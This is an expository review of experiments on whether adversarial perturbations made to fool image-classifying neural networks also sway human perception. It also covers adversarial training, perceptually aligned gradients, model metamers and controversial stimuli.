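In the human experiment, 38 people saw photographs from three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. Each image appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and the participant pressed one of two buttons. Pixel values could change by up to 32 levels, about an eighth of the full range, which was enough for people to notice on the screen. The researchers removed photographs whose overall colour revealed the answer, such as those of pets on large lawns, which nearly always showed dogs.

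Any noise might cause mistakes when people see an image only briefly, so participants also saw control images with the perturbation flipped upside down. The flipped perturbation is just as large and has nearly the same statistics, but it no longer lines up with the photograph.

| Pair | Participants | Less accurate with altered than with original images | Less accurate with altered than with flipped-control images | Significance of the difference from the control |
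|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 35 | 29 | 22 | p < 0.001 |
| Spider or snake | 24 | 19 | 16 | p = 0.05 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 | p < 0.001 |

Most participants made more errors with the altered images than with the flipped control, but around a third did not. The average difference in error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points, according to the later analysis by Veerabadran and colleagues.

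The flipped control doesn't rule out that the perturbation causes mistakes by hiding part of the animal. A perturbation computed for a particular photograph may break up the outline of a cat's ear, while the flipped version breaks up a patch of carpet. People would then make more mistakes with the unflipped version because they can't see the ear, even if nothing in the image looks like a dog.

To address this objection, the researchers also took a photograph of something else entirely, such as an airplane, altered it towards "cat" or "dog", and still asked participants to choose between cat and dog. Both answers were wrong, and hiding parts of an airplane gives no one a reason to prefer "dog". The limit on changes was slightly higher here, at 40 levels. For all three pairs of classes, participants chose the targeted class significantly more often than chance. The bias was strongest for spiders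 and snakes, weaker for pets and weakest for vegetables. It was significant among participants' fastest responses but not their slowest, which suggests that they were not inspecting the images carefully to decide.

This condition is the best evidence in the 2018 study that the perturbations carried some information about the target class. Elsayed and colleagues did not test what that information was, but when they looked through the images, they noticed that the attack had broken up some edges and strengthened others, changed textures, and made use of dark areas, where a small change is easier to see.

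The altered images generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. Feedback within the visual system, which takes time, may protect people from such perturbations. Or people may still be vulnerable, but to different perturbations that an attack on networks without feedback would not find. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Some of the difference remained when Veerabadran and colleagues later gave 50 other people the cat-or-dog task without a time limit. These participants made errors on 13.5% of the altered images and 8.9% of the controls. The researchers took this as a sign that the perturbations were partly hiding the animal, which would also explain some of the original effect.

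### Comparing two versions of one photograph

Experiment 1 in the 2023 paper by Veerabadran and colleagues republishes results from the 2018 study rather than replicating them. It has the same 38 participants and the same numbers for each pair, and according to a note on the data, the experiment first appeared in the 2018 paper. The independent evidence comes from Experiments 2 to 5, which recruited new people online.

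These experiments had no time limit and used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and picked the one that looked more like a given thing. Both versions contain the original object, so it cannot guide the choice.

Veerabadran and colleagues computed the perturbations against six networks. At each step of the attack they rotated, shrank or shifted the image at random, so that the effect would have a better chance of surviving different screens and seating positions. The designs differ in what they can rule out:

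| Experiment | What people compared | Question | Explanation it rules out | Weakness that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the 2018 data) | Altered and flipped-control images, one at a time and very briefly | Cat or dog? | Any noise of this size causes the errors, wherever it falls | Large changes may hide parts of the object |
| 2 | A cat altered to raise the networks' "cat" score and the same cat altered to lower it | Which is more cat-like? | The effect needs brief viewing or large changes | One version may simply be sharper |
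| 3 | An omelet altered towards "cat" and the same omelet with that perturbation mirrored | Which is more cat-like? | The two perturbations differ in size or general statistics | One version may look more distorted |
| 4 | An omelet altered towards "cat" and the same omelet altered towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? Or: which is more truck-like? | People prefer one image whatever the question | The question makes little sense |

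In Experiment 3, people found the properly aligned perturbations more distorting than the mirrored ones, but a follow-up indicated that they didn't base their choices on this. Experiment 4 provides more direct evidence, because people responded differently to the same two images depending on the question. Someone who always picked the sharper omelet would show no bias overall.

About 390 people took part in each of Experiments 2, 3 and 4. Averaged over the four budgets, they chose in the direction of the perturbation 53% to 55% of the time in Experiment 2 and 55% to 57% of the time in Experiments 3 and 4 (95% confidence intervals). In all three experiments, the bias was reliably above chance even at a budget of 2 levels, and it grew with the budget, though faster for some target classes than for others.

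Participants were unaware of the effect and typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily, according to *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), an account for general readers by two members of the team. Both Google papers warn that such perturbations might one day manipulate people's impressions of, for example, a politician, but neither tested this.

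At 2 levels, people in Experiment 4 made the predicted choice 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that the attack had not used. If the perturbation decides some choices and the rest are guesses, half of which go the predicted way, it would decide about 4% of people's choices and about 71% of the network's.

An image's effect on the network also only weakly predicts its effect on people. Veerabadran and colleagues compared the bias of people and of an unseen network image by image, and found correlations of 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in the three experiments. All three are statistically significant, but choosing the images that most affect the network would give an attacker only a little more influence over people.

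The simulated retina mattered less than the 2018 team had suspected. When they altered a picture of a cat that already looked a little like a dog, the result looked less dog-like if they removed the retina or used fewer networks. In the 2023 experiments, however, the researchers could not detect a reliably strong benefit from the retina and called it "not essential". This may be because a viewer with unlimited time can look directly at any part of the image, while the simulation blurs everything away from the centre.

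### Why some of the effect carries over

When perturbations transfer from one network to another, both networks must be sensitive to the same thing. The most influential account of what that is comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any number f(x) that a program can calculate from an image. Let the label y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

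E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E is the average over all images. The feature is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after an attacker has made the worst change δ that the budget allows:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

In an invented example, a faint, fine-grained pattern is 1 level stronger than average in photographs of cats and 1 level weaker in photographs of dogs. Nobody would notice it, but a network that adds it up over thousands of pixels could use it to tell the animals apart quite accurately. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 2 levels can reverse the pattern, turning +1 into −1. The same change would barely affect the outline of an ear that is 50 levels darker than its background. Both features are useful, but only the outline is robust.

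Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. To test whether networks learn such fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each photograph in a training set until a standard network misclassified it, and then gave it that wrong label. A picture that still obviously showed a dog to a person might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

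| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered photographs, wrong label chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered photographs, wrong label chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% |

Guessing among ten classes would give 10%. In the last row, the labels followed a fixed rule, so every dog might be labelled "cat". A network that learned from visible shapes would then call real dogs cats and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the perturbations, and what it learned also works on real photographs.

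This helps to explain transfer. If fragile but useful patterns exist in the photographs themselves, networks with different designs and different training images will tend to find the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five designs on the mislabelled set. The designs that learned more from it were also the ones that the original network's perturbations fooled more often. Zack M. Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the website LessWrong, puts the point in terms of software: if these failures were just bugs, it would be odd for independently written programs to share them. (A reader objected that programmers often do write the same bug.)

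Fragile features do not account for every adversarial example, and Ilyas and colleagues never claimed they did. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for images that exploit a blind spot in one trained network without adding or removing any useful feature. High-dimensional geometry may also contribute. The LessWrong essay describes a network trained to distinguish points on two spheres, one inside the other. It made no errors on 10 million test points, but its boundary was in the wrong place along most axes, so an attacker could still find points it misclassified.

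These findings do not explain an effect on people, because the features in the mislabelled training set are deliberately ones that people do not use. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests a link. It argues that some fragile features respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but are entangled with meaningful ones, while others are accidents of a particular collection of photographs. A perturbation that draws on the entangled kind may also contain a trace of something people recognise.

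Veerabadran and colleagues' Experiment 5 produced results that fit this idea. It compared perturbations from convolutional networks with perturbations from self-attention networks, which divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other. People saw one image of each kind, both altered towards the same class by up to 16 levels, and chose which looked more like that class. They reliably preferred the self-attention version. The average preference was 0.91 standard deviations from chance, compared with about 0.2 for the 2-level changes in the earlier experiments.

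The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, often running along edges in the photograph. People's preferences also correlated weakly (0.16) with the difference in edge strength between the two versions. So faint shapes in the perturbations may be part of what sways people.

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that both people and networks are sensitive to higher-order statistics of natural images, which are regularities that involve many pixels at once, beyond overall brightness and contrast. They doubt that this is because the networks are structured like the brain, since changes computed to fool self-attention networks, which are less like the visual cortex, sway people at least as much. The conclusion is plausible but broad, and no experiment has yet isolated a particular statistic and shown that changing it alone produces the bias.

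### Why the effect on people is weak

Inattention explains very little of the gap between people and networks. If participants had answered at random on a fifth of the trials, this would have lowered a true rate of 52.5% only to 52%, and both figures are far below 85.3%.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical discussion of the Ilyas result, describes two possible reasons why people cannot recognise fragile features: their eyes may not be sharp enough, or their minds may be unable to grasp fine patterns spread over a whole image. It also raises the question of whether people would use these features to classify things if they could see them.

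Veerabadran and colleagues point to differences in how people and classifiers learn and how they are structured. Classifiers learn from millions of labelled photographs, which are a poor substitute for the visual experience of a person moving through a three-dimensional world. They learn only to classify, while people also use vision to reach for things, avoid them and find their way. Most classifiers have no explicit representation of depth or of separate objects, and signals pass through them in only one direction. Some evidence supports each factor, since networks become harder to fool when researchers train them on more data or several tasks, or add a representation of depth or feedback connections. But this evidence comes from changing networks and does not show how much each factor protects people.

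How weakly the perturbations affect people also depends on the surrogate network used to compute them. Perturbations computed against robust networks, which are trained on adversarial examples, shift people's answers much more than the perturbations in the Google studies did.

### Guessing the label of a meaningless pattern

Some adversarial images are made without starting from a photograph. In 2015, researchers generated abstract patterns with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the ones that raise a network's score. The network confidently labeled the patterns as familiar objects. It classified a set of crossing red lines as a baseball, for example, and what looks like television static as a robin. The researchers described such images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

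In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told participants that a machine had given each image a surprising label and asked them to guess the label. Most participants did better than chance in eight experiments, which included altered digits, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with a misleading surface texture.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the same data. They objected to the main measure, the percentage of participants who beat chance, because it does not reveal by how much. In the experiment with 48 possible labels, guessing gives one match in 48 on average, so two matches were enough to count as beating chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of those with exactly one match. By this method, Dujmović and colleagues calculated, 45%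 of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with the machine. They preferred to report how often people chose the machine's label on average:

| Images and choices | Participants who beat chance | Average agreement with the machine | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "guess the machine's answer" | 88% | 10% | 2% |
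| Patterns, 48 labels, "what is this?" | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Static, eight images to match to a label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine other digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with a misleading texture, two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The two measures give very different impressions of the same answers. In the experiments with 48 labels, about 90% of people agreed with the machine more often than expected by chance, but none of the 335 participants agreed with it on even half of the images.

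Agreement also varied widely between images. One pattern labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence, but on 21 of the 48 patterns, agreement was at or below chance. Zhou and Firestone had found that the machine's label was among people's five most popular choices for 63% of the patterns, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Dujmović and colleagues add that the label ranked only ninth or tenth on average. People evidently see something relevant in many of the patterns, but seldom enough to single out one object.

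Dujmović and colleagues suspected that participants were using simple clues such as colour to rule out unsuitable labels. To test this, they took ten of the patterns and offered four labels for each. When the three alternatives to the network's label were random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. When the alternatives were also close matches for the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%. For example, the network classified a fluorescent orange curve as a volcano, and the close alternatives were lighter, missile and table lamp, which can also contain a glowing curve.

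The researchers picked these alternatives by eye to be as tempting as possible, so the 28.5% is not a neutral estimate of how well people can read the patterns. It is still a fair comparison with the network, because the network gave its own label more than 99% of the probability with all 1,000 labels available, including lighter, missile and table lamp.

Other choices of image lowered the agreement further. Each label had several patterns, and when the researchers used the ones that a separate group had judged least like the object, people agreed with the machine less often than chance, even though the network was just as confident. The researchers also generated their own static-like images to fool two networks. Participants matched these to labels at exactly the rate expected from guessing, and no image did significantly better.

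The number of networks that agreed on a label made little difference to how often people chose it. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same confident label. People still did well at picking that label when the alternatives were random, but did slightly worse than chance when the alternatives were tempting. This casts some doubt on the Google studies' assumption that an image with the same effect on many networks is more likely to affect people. But these images did not start from photographs and were not selected for small changes, so the result does not apply directly to those studies.

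Zhou and Firestone had already conceded that participants probably did not truly recognise most of the images. They distinguished between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. Neither a classifier's answers nor the participants' could show this difference, because both had to be labels from a list.

The two teams disagree more sharply about the role of eyesight. Zhou and Firestone argue that people may miss many perturbations because their eyes cannot detect them or their screens cannot display them. In one famous example, a network mistakes a panda for a gibbon after a change that is often too small to alter any pixel value on a monitor. Dujmović and colleagues reply that other attacks change an object's colours or turn it to an unusual angle. People see those changes clearly and still name the object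 correctly.

### Images that only machines can read

An ordinary attack looks for a small change that alters the network's answer. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reverses both conditions and looks for a large change that leaves the answer the same:

‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ ε and f(x′) = y

Borji altered CIFAR-10 photographs, which measure only 32 by 32 pixels, under two conditions. Each altered image had to be at least a set distance from the original, and the network had to keep labelling it correctly. At the largest distance, an L2 norm of 16, the average change is about 74 levels per colour value. The object disappears into coloured noise, but the network still gives the right label with almost complete confidence.

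Five people then tried to name the objects in images altered by different amounts. They also saw the same photographs with random noise of equal magnitude. A second network classified the altered images.

| L2 norm of the change | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network under attack | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second network | 93% | 97% | 80% | 64% | 49% |
| People, altered images | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 8% |
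| People, random noise of equal size | 85% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 5% |

At the largest change, people chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. The percentages are rough because there were so few participants, and the 8% is one correct answer out of 12. The fall in accuracy is too steep to be chance, but people did about as badly with random noise, so the attack probably has no special power to hide things from them. There is just too much noise to see through. The unusual result is that the network keeps its answer.

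Many of these "machine-readable" images are classified correctly only by the network that Borji used to make them. The second network did much better than people but misclassified about half of the images. With larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, a second network still labeled only about 10% of the images correctly at one large distance and practically none at greater distances.

Reznik and colleagues show how far such peculiarities can go even when people find the images easy to classify. For each of 1,008 images, they used an image generator to search for a picture that one of four robust classifiers would confidently label as, say, a lion and another as a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels without a time limit, with ten judging each image.

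Ten people judged each image, and they mostly agreed: the majority answer of the other nine predicted an individual's choice about 86% of the time. The four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images that targeted them. The two classifiers targeted by an image always disagree, so exactly one of them matches any given answer, and the four figures have to average 50%. But a classifier that judged the images as people do would have scored about 86%, and the others would have scored well below 50%. None of the four came close to 86%, even on images where all ten people gave the same answer.

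The same four classifiers matched people 65% to 72% of the time on images that targeted two of the other classifiers. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust classifiers that had not been used to make the images. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

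## Stronger perturbations from adversarially trained networks

In experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, perturbations computed against robust networks stopped people from reporting the original animal about 90% of the time. Pixel changes of about the same overall size had moved people's choices by only a few percentage points in earlier experiments at Google. Most of the difference in effect seems to come from how the researchers trained the network.

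### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training adjusts a network's internal settings, θ, to make the loss L small on average over many labelled photographs. The loss is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

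Here x is a photograph, y is its correct label, S is the set of perturbations within the budget, and E is the average over photographs. The inner problem is to find the perturbation that does the most damage, and the outer problem is to choose settings that keep that damage small.

For each batch of photographs, the program starts from a random perturbation and follows the gradient for a few steps to raise the loss. Whenever the perturbation exceeds the budget, the program shrinks it back to the limit. It then trains the network on the altered photographs with their original labels and starts a new attack on the updated network. Gaziv and colleagues used seven attack steps per batch for their main network, so each update took roughly eight times as much computation as in ordinary training.

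The inner search is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. Much worse perturbations may exist, but an attacker who follows gradients is unlikely to find them. Mądry and colleagues' best networks correctly classified over 89% of handwritten digits and 46% of CIFAR-10 photographs under the strongest attacks they tried.

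### Why the perturbations contain recognisable shapes

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a simplified example to show how a network can lose accuracy by giving up fragile features. An image has one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak features, each of which leans only slightly towards the correct label. If the average lean is 0.03, a classifier that adds up the weak features is right more than 99% of the time, but it is wrong more than 99% of the time once an attacker shifts each feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label.

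A network trained against this attacker performs best if it ignores the weak features, which limits its accuracy to 95%. Changing its answer then requires changing the strong feature. In photographs, strong features tend to be visible ones that people also use.

Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise when plotted, while those of robust networks followed edges and other visible structure. When attacks on robust networks were allowed to change an image substantially, they often produced pictures that looked like examples of another class. The researchers judged this by eye and did not test it on participants.

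Other kinds of robust training have the same effect. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found it with randomized smoothing, which averages a network's answers over many noisy copies of an image.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a geometric explanation. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and natural images occupy a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all combinations. Moving along the surface turns one plausible picture into another, while moving off it adds static. Srinivas and colleagues compare how much a network's output f changes when the noise u is purely off the surface and when it goes in all directions:

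E[ (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ] / E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ] ≤ ρ

For very small noise u, the output changes by about ∇f · u. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the ratio is therefore the squared length of the gradient's off-surface part divided by that of the whole gradient. In a network with ρ = 0.05, at least 95% of the gradient's squared length lies along the surface, so an attacker who follows the gradient moves mostly towards other plausible pictures.

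Adversarial training penalises sensitivity equally in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues argue that sensitivity along the surface nevertheless survives because the network must also tell real photographs apart, and these differ along the surface. They distinguish weak, well-matched and excessive robustness, so the most robust network need not have the most human-looking gradients.

The same contrast appears in networks used to predict brain responses. According to *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025), images computed with the ordinary versions contained uninterpretable noise. The robust versions needed larger perturbations, but these changed the picture in meaningful ways.

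### Nine animals shown for 200 milliseconds

Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 people through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. The nine options were dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. A session included 100 pictures from the main experiment, mixed with unaltered photographs.

The researchers computed the perturbations with four versions of the classifier ResNet-50. One was trained normally, and the other three were trained adversarially, with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10 for the attacks used in training. The perturbations in the experiment had separate budgets of up to 50. Some attacks were untargeted, and others targeted one of the other eight animals.

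The network trained at a budget of 3 worked best. With a perturbation of norm 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the perturbation targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time.

Random guessing would pick the target 11% of the time, but that overstates the baseline, because people who recognise a dog rarely answer "crab". With the ordinary network's perturbations, people chose the target less than 10% of the time at every norm up to 30. The rate passed 10% at a norm of only 9 with perturbations from the network trained at 3, and at a norm of 11 with those from the network trained at 10. Perturbations from the network trained at 1 were much weaker.

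Gaziv and colleagues also tried blending each photograph with a real photograph of the target animal. Two photographs typically differ by about 130, so a budget of 30 allows only about 23% of the second to be blended in. This faint overlay did not make people choose the target more often. The robust network's changes were much more effective for their size.

The effect did not depend on one set of photographs:

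| Starting image | Answers that named the target animal |
|---|---|
| Photographs from the original collection | 60% |
| Photographs of the same animals from other sources | 51% |
| Arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

The figure for random noise is less impressive than it looks. The results for some target animals were often unconvincing. Noise also contains no other animal to distract from the target, so a participant choosing among nine animals may need only a hint of the right one.

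The researchers could also target new categories without retraining the network. They averaged the network's internal response to 60 photographs of an animal, then altered other pictures until the network's response to them was similar to that average. This was somewhat less effective. In another test, they targeted two animals at once, such as a frog and a bird, and the altered pictures often combined features of both instead of showing them side by side.

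People were still less sensitive than networks, and needed perturbations about twice as large as a robust network did to make errors at the same rate. For this comparison, Gaziv and colleagues used a second robust network of the same design, trained from a different random start, so that the perturbations directly targeted neither the people nor the network being tested. The gap between people and ordinary networks is far wider. Gaziv and colleagues regard their results as a lower limit on human sensitivity, because smaller perturbations might work if they were generated using a network that resembled human vision more closely.

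### A flaw in vision or a different picture

Gaziv and colleagues lean towards treating these answers as failures of vision rather than fair descriptions of what the altered pictures show. They describe the perturbations as "wormholes" that lead from one percept to a very different one nearby, and suggest that people have massive, previously undetected "bugs" in their visual processing. Their main reason is that the changes are small, since random noise with a norm of 30 leaves recognition intact.

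But a change of that size can add a recognisable object, which random noise of the same norm does not. Such a change is enough to draw a black line one pixel wide and 300 pixels long on a white background. In a picture 224 pixels wide, that line could form a circle 95 pixels across or a simple outline of a fish, and seeing a fish there would not count as a flaw in vision.

Adversarial-example researchers had already drawn this distinction. Tsipras and colleagues allowed perturbations with a norm of up to 40 for their most striking pictures, and noted that perturbations this large could "truly change the class of the image", which would make it impossible to train a network to resist them. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, argue that when people and the attacked network agree that a heavily altered image belongs to a new class, the image is a valid example of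 that class and the attack has failed.

In follow-up experiments, Gaziv and colleagues showed pictures for 100 to 800 milliseconds, and viewing time made little difference to how often people failed to identify the original animal. This is some evidence that people weren't simply misreading the pictures in haste, because a longer look should then have helped, as unlimited time did in the 2018 Google study. However, the longest exposure was under a second, so people might still correct themselves after careful inspection.

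Participants also had to choose the best of nine labels, so they could not report a dog with claws, a blend of two animals or an obviously edited photograph. Someone who chose "crab" may still have thought the picture looked unlike an ordinary photograph of a crab. Dujmović and colleagues found that agreement between people and networks can depend heavily on the available answers. That criticism applies less strongly here, because the original animal was always among the nine options and people usually rejected it.

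A comparison with the untimed experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues at Google shows that the size of the perturbation alone cannot explain the effect. Their largest budget let each pixel value change by up to 16 levels out of 255. Each picture had 196,608 values (256 × 256 pixels in three color channels), so the L2 norm of the change was at most (16/255) × √196,608, or about 27.8.

| | Untimed Google experiments | Gaziv and colleagues |
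|---|---|---|
| Networks used for the attack | Ordinary | Robust |
| Largest L2 norm | 27.8 | 30 for the main results |
| Root-mean-square change per value | At most 16 levels | At most 19.7 levels |
| Limit on a single value | 16 levels | None, apart from black and white |
| Viewing time | Unlimited | 200 ms |
| Question | Which of two versions looks more like a cat? | Which of nine animals is this? |

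The percentages from the two designs are not directly comparable. When people compare two versions of one photograph, even a faint resemblance to a cat can affect their choice. Naming the animal in a single picture is a much harder test, because the perturbation has to outweigh the features of the original animal.

Veerabadran and colleagues also ran a test closer to Gaziv and colleagues' task, in which people classified single pictures with changes of 16 levels and made relatively few errors. The perturbations from Gaziv and colleagues' robust network had almost the same L2 norm, but they made people choose something other than the original animal about 90% of the time. Different photographs, categories and viewing times could explain part of this difference. But Gaziv and colleagues also tested perturbations from an ordinary network, using the same photographs and viewing time, and these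 had almost no effect on people.

Being able to change individual pixels a lot is probably not the main reason either. Gaziv and colleagues generated some pictures with a limit on how much each pixel value could change instead, and the changes looked about equally effective by eye.

At a norm of 30, a change in the picture therefore explains most of the results better than a flaw in human vision does. The robust network has added enough of another animal for people to recognise it. It is surprising that so few pixel changes are enough, and that a program can find them for almost any photograph without human guidance. At smaller norms, the evidence for a flaw is weak because the effect is small. The 1% limit in Wichmann and Geirhos's crocodile conjecture corresponds to a norm of at most 3.9, and at that size the best perturbations produced the target answer less than 10% of the time.

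### Altered pictures as teaching material

If these perturbations add real features of a category, they should also be able to make pictures easier to recognise. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *L-WISE* by using a robust network to alter pictures towards their correct category instead of a wrong one. The changes raise the network's logit for the correct category, which is the score it uses to calculate that category's probability.

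In the first experiment, 62 people saw animal photographs for 17 milliseconds each and chose from 16 categories. They correctly categorized 75% of the original photographs and 84% of those altered with a budget of 20. The gain was larger for difficult photographs. Three conventional methods for improving contrast and lighting, including the "Auto" setting in Adobe Lightroom, had no significant effect, although they changed the pixels more.

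The same logit predicted which unaltered photographs people would find hard. Talbot and colleagues combined the two uses in a training course for beginners. At first, the course shows only the easiest 10% of photographs and alters them with a budget of 8. After every 16 trials, it adds harder photographs and halves the budget. The last 32 of the 128 training trials use unaltered photographs of any difficulty.

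Participants learned to distinguish four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or healthy and precancerous colon tissue. For most experiments, the researchers replaced the category names with random Greek ones, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Everyone then took a test with unaltered, randomly chosen pictures and no feedback.

Compared with ordinary training, the course increased people's margin over chance accuracy by 58% for moths, 72% for skin lesions and 33% for colon tissue. Accuracy itself rose from 47% to 60% for moths and from 38% to 47% for skin lesions, and guessing would give 25% on either task. People also finished the same number of training trials 20% to 23% faster.

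Talbot and colleagues tested the parts of the course separately:

| Training pictures | Test accuracy, moths | Test accuracy, skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Random and unaltered | 47% | 38% |
| Altered, strongest changes first | 58% | 45% |
| Altered, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Selected by difficulty, easiest first | 49% | 44% |
| Selected by difficulty, in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| Full course | 60% | 47% |

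Altered pictures helped on their own, especially when the changes faded over time. Selecting easier pictures could help about as much. The full course, which combined both methods, was faster than the better method alone but not significantly more accurate.

The test used unaltered pictures, so people must have learned something that real moths and lesions also have. For example, the program enlarged the distinctive wing spots of one moth species. In an animal photograph labelled "antelope", it blurred or nearly erased the buffalo in the background. These results support the view that a robust network's perturbations contain genuine information about a category, although the learning experiments used budgets much smaller than 30.

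The method can also mislead learners. With large perturbation budgets, pictures of harmless moles all turned into similar smooth blobs, which hid how varied real moles are. The skin-lesion photographs came mostly from people with pale skin, so the program may make every melanoma look more like one on pale skin. Talbot and colleagues say researchers must investigate such biases before anyone uses the method in medical training.

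### What robust networks ignore

Adversarial training addresses the problem that a network can respond to changes people ignore. A network can also fail to respond to changes people notice, which Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested for in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*.

A model metamer is an image that starts as random noise and is adjusted until it produces almost the same activity as a photograph at a chosen stage of a network. The network treats the two images as equivalent from that stage onwards. People in the experiment only had to sort the metamer into one of 16 categories. They did not have to find it indistinguishable from the photograph, as in the peripheral-vision experiments on metamers. If the network ignores only what people ignore when they recognise objects, people should still be able to categorise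 the metamer correctly.

For ordinary networks, people easily recognised metamers from early stages, but recognition fell to near chance for the last stages, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified these metamers as confidently as the original photographs. Neither training without labels nor training a network to rely more on shape than on texture solved the problem.

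For all five robust vision networks that Feather and colleagues first tested, adversarial training made the metamers significantly easier for people to recognise. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not help. Encouraging smoothness while generating an ordinary network's metamers helped somewhat, but less than adversarial training. People still found the late-stage metamers of every robust network much harder to recognise than natural photographs.

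More robust networks did not reliably match human perception better. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and how well people recognised the metamers was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. In another comparison, two modified networks resisted attacks about equally well, but one had much more recognisable metamers. Adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, but apparently not because of the robustness itself.

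Much of the mismatch is specific to individual networks. People tended to recognise a network's metamers when other networks did too. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) builds on this by matching a picture to several networks, switching between them every few steps. Its late-stage metamers can look natural and recognisable, unlike those from single networks.

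Whether these pictures are recognisable also depends on the search method. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a gradient-free search to find pictures that are very different from a photograph but leave a network's response nearly unchanged. When the search targeted late stages of ordinary networks, other networks recognised the resulting pictures far more often than they recognised metamers, even though the pictures were further from the original. An unrecognisable metamer proves that a network is insensitive to something important to people, but it may not be typical of the pictures that produce the same response.

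### Images on which robust networks disagree

Golan and colleagues devised a test that avoids the problem of deciding what an altered image really shows. They search for a controversial stimulus, an image that two networks classify differently and with confidence. In its simplest form, the score for an image x is

c(x) = min{ P_A(a | x), P_B(b | x) }

where P_A(a | x) is the probability that network A gives to class a, and P_B(b | x) is the probability that network B gives to class b. The score is high only if both networks are confident. Whatever people answer, they cannot agree with both, so every such image counts against at least one network.

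In an experiment on handwritten digits, 30 people judged 720 of these images. Images designed to make two ordinary networks disagree usually looked meaningless to people. When one network had been adversarially trained with an L2 budget, the images contained traces of recognisable digits, and people tended to agree with that network. This is further evidence in favour of adversarial training, but only in comparison with ordinary networks.

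Reznik and colleagues looked for images that robust networks would classify differently. Earlier attempts that changed pixels directly had often produced unrecognisable images, so the team searched among the outputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet. The search adjusted 128 numbers that control the picture's random variation and two that set the mixture of the two target categories. In each round, the program tried 22 candidates and shifted the search towards those that raised each network's confidence in its own target category.

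The four networks form six pairs, and the eight categories give 56 ways to assign a different category to each network in a pair. The researchers ran the search eight times for every combination and kept the three images with the highest scores, which gave the 1,008 images. They ran extra searches when fewer than three images qualified. They selected the images without considering how people would classify them.

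The four networks predicted participants' choices only at chance level (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority answer of the other participants predicted them 85% to 87% of the time. Uncertainty among participants does not explain the networks' poor predictions. When participants said they were certain, the networks still scored between 48% and 53%, and the other participants' majority answer scored about 93%.

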